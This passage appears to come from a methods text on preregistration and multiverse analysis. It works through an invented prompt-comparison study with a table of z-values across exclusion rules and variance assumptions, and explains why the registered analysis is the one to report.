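Some deviations affect the proof that a plan existed rather than the analysis itself. In their fourth study, Xu and Chen did not commit certain hashes before the first run on reserved data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, and these would have shown that the inputs to the models hadn't changed. Xu and Chen therefore call all of that study's results descriptive, although they had registered the plan. This is stricter than most readers would demand, but without the hashes, outsiders have to trust that the inputs stayed the same.

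### Showing every reasonable analysis

A team can also do a *multiverse analysis*, running every defensible analysis and publishing all the results. A *specification curve* plots those results in order of size and marks the choices behind each. Vaccaro suggests registering the full set of analyses in advance, along with a rule for summarising them, because a team that picks its robustness checks after seeing the data can leave out those that undercut its conclusion.

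The next table shows the expected *z* for the invented study's net preference under the four exclusion rules and three uncertainty calculations. It uses the correlations assumed earlier, and assumes that six raters clicked at random and that the speed rule caught exactly those six.

| Exclusion rule (invented study) | Only requests vary | Only raters vary | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 2.31 | 2.40 | 1.92 |
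| Exclude after two failed checks | 2.35 | 2.44 | 1.94 |
| Exclude after one failed check | 2.29 | 2.28 | 1.87 |
| Exclude fast raters | 2.37 | 2.47 | 1.95 |

The exclusion rule hardly matters here. Every analysis that lets only requests or only raters vary gives a significant result, but *z* falls just short of 1.96 in every analysis that lets both vary. Dropping the ties, splitting them and fitting the Rao–Kupper model give almost the same *z*, so these three treatments produce 24 significant results in favour of the new prompt and 12 non-significant ones.

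The other 12 analyses count every tie as a loss. They give the new prompt a share of about 42%, which is significantly below 50% if the same correlations apply, so the 48 analyses include a clear win, a clear defeat and an uncertain result. But these 12 don't belong in the multiverse, which should include only analyses that answer the same question. They test whether the new prompt wins more than half of all judgments, while the team's estimand is net preference.

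The team also shouldn't decide by counting how many of the remaining 36 analyses are significant. The 24 significant ones all ignore variation in either raters or requests, while the estimand covers new users and new requests. The registered analysis keeps every rater and accounts for both kinds of variation, so the team should report its result, a net preference of 8.3 points with a *z* of 1.92, which isn't significant at the 5% level.
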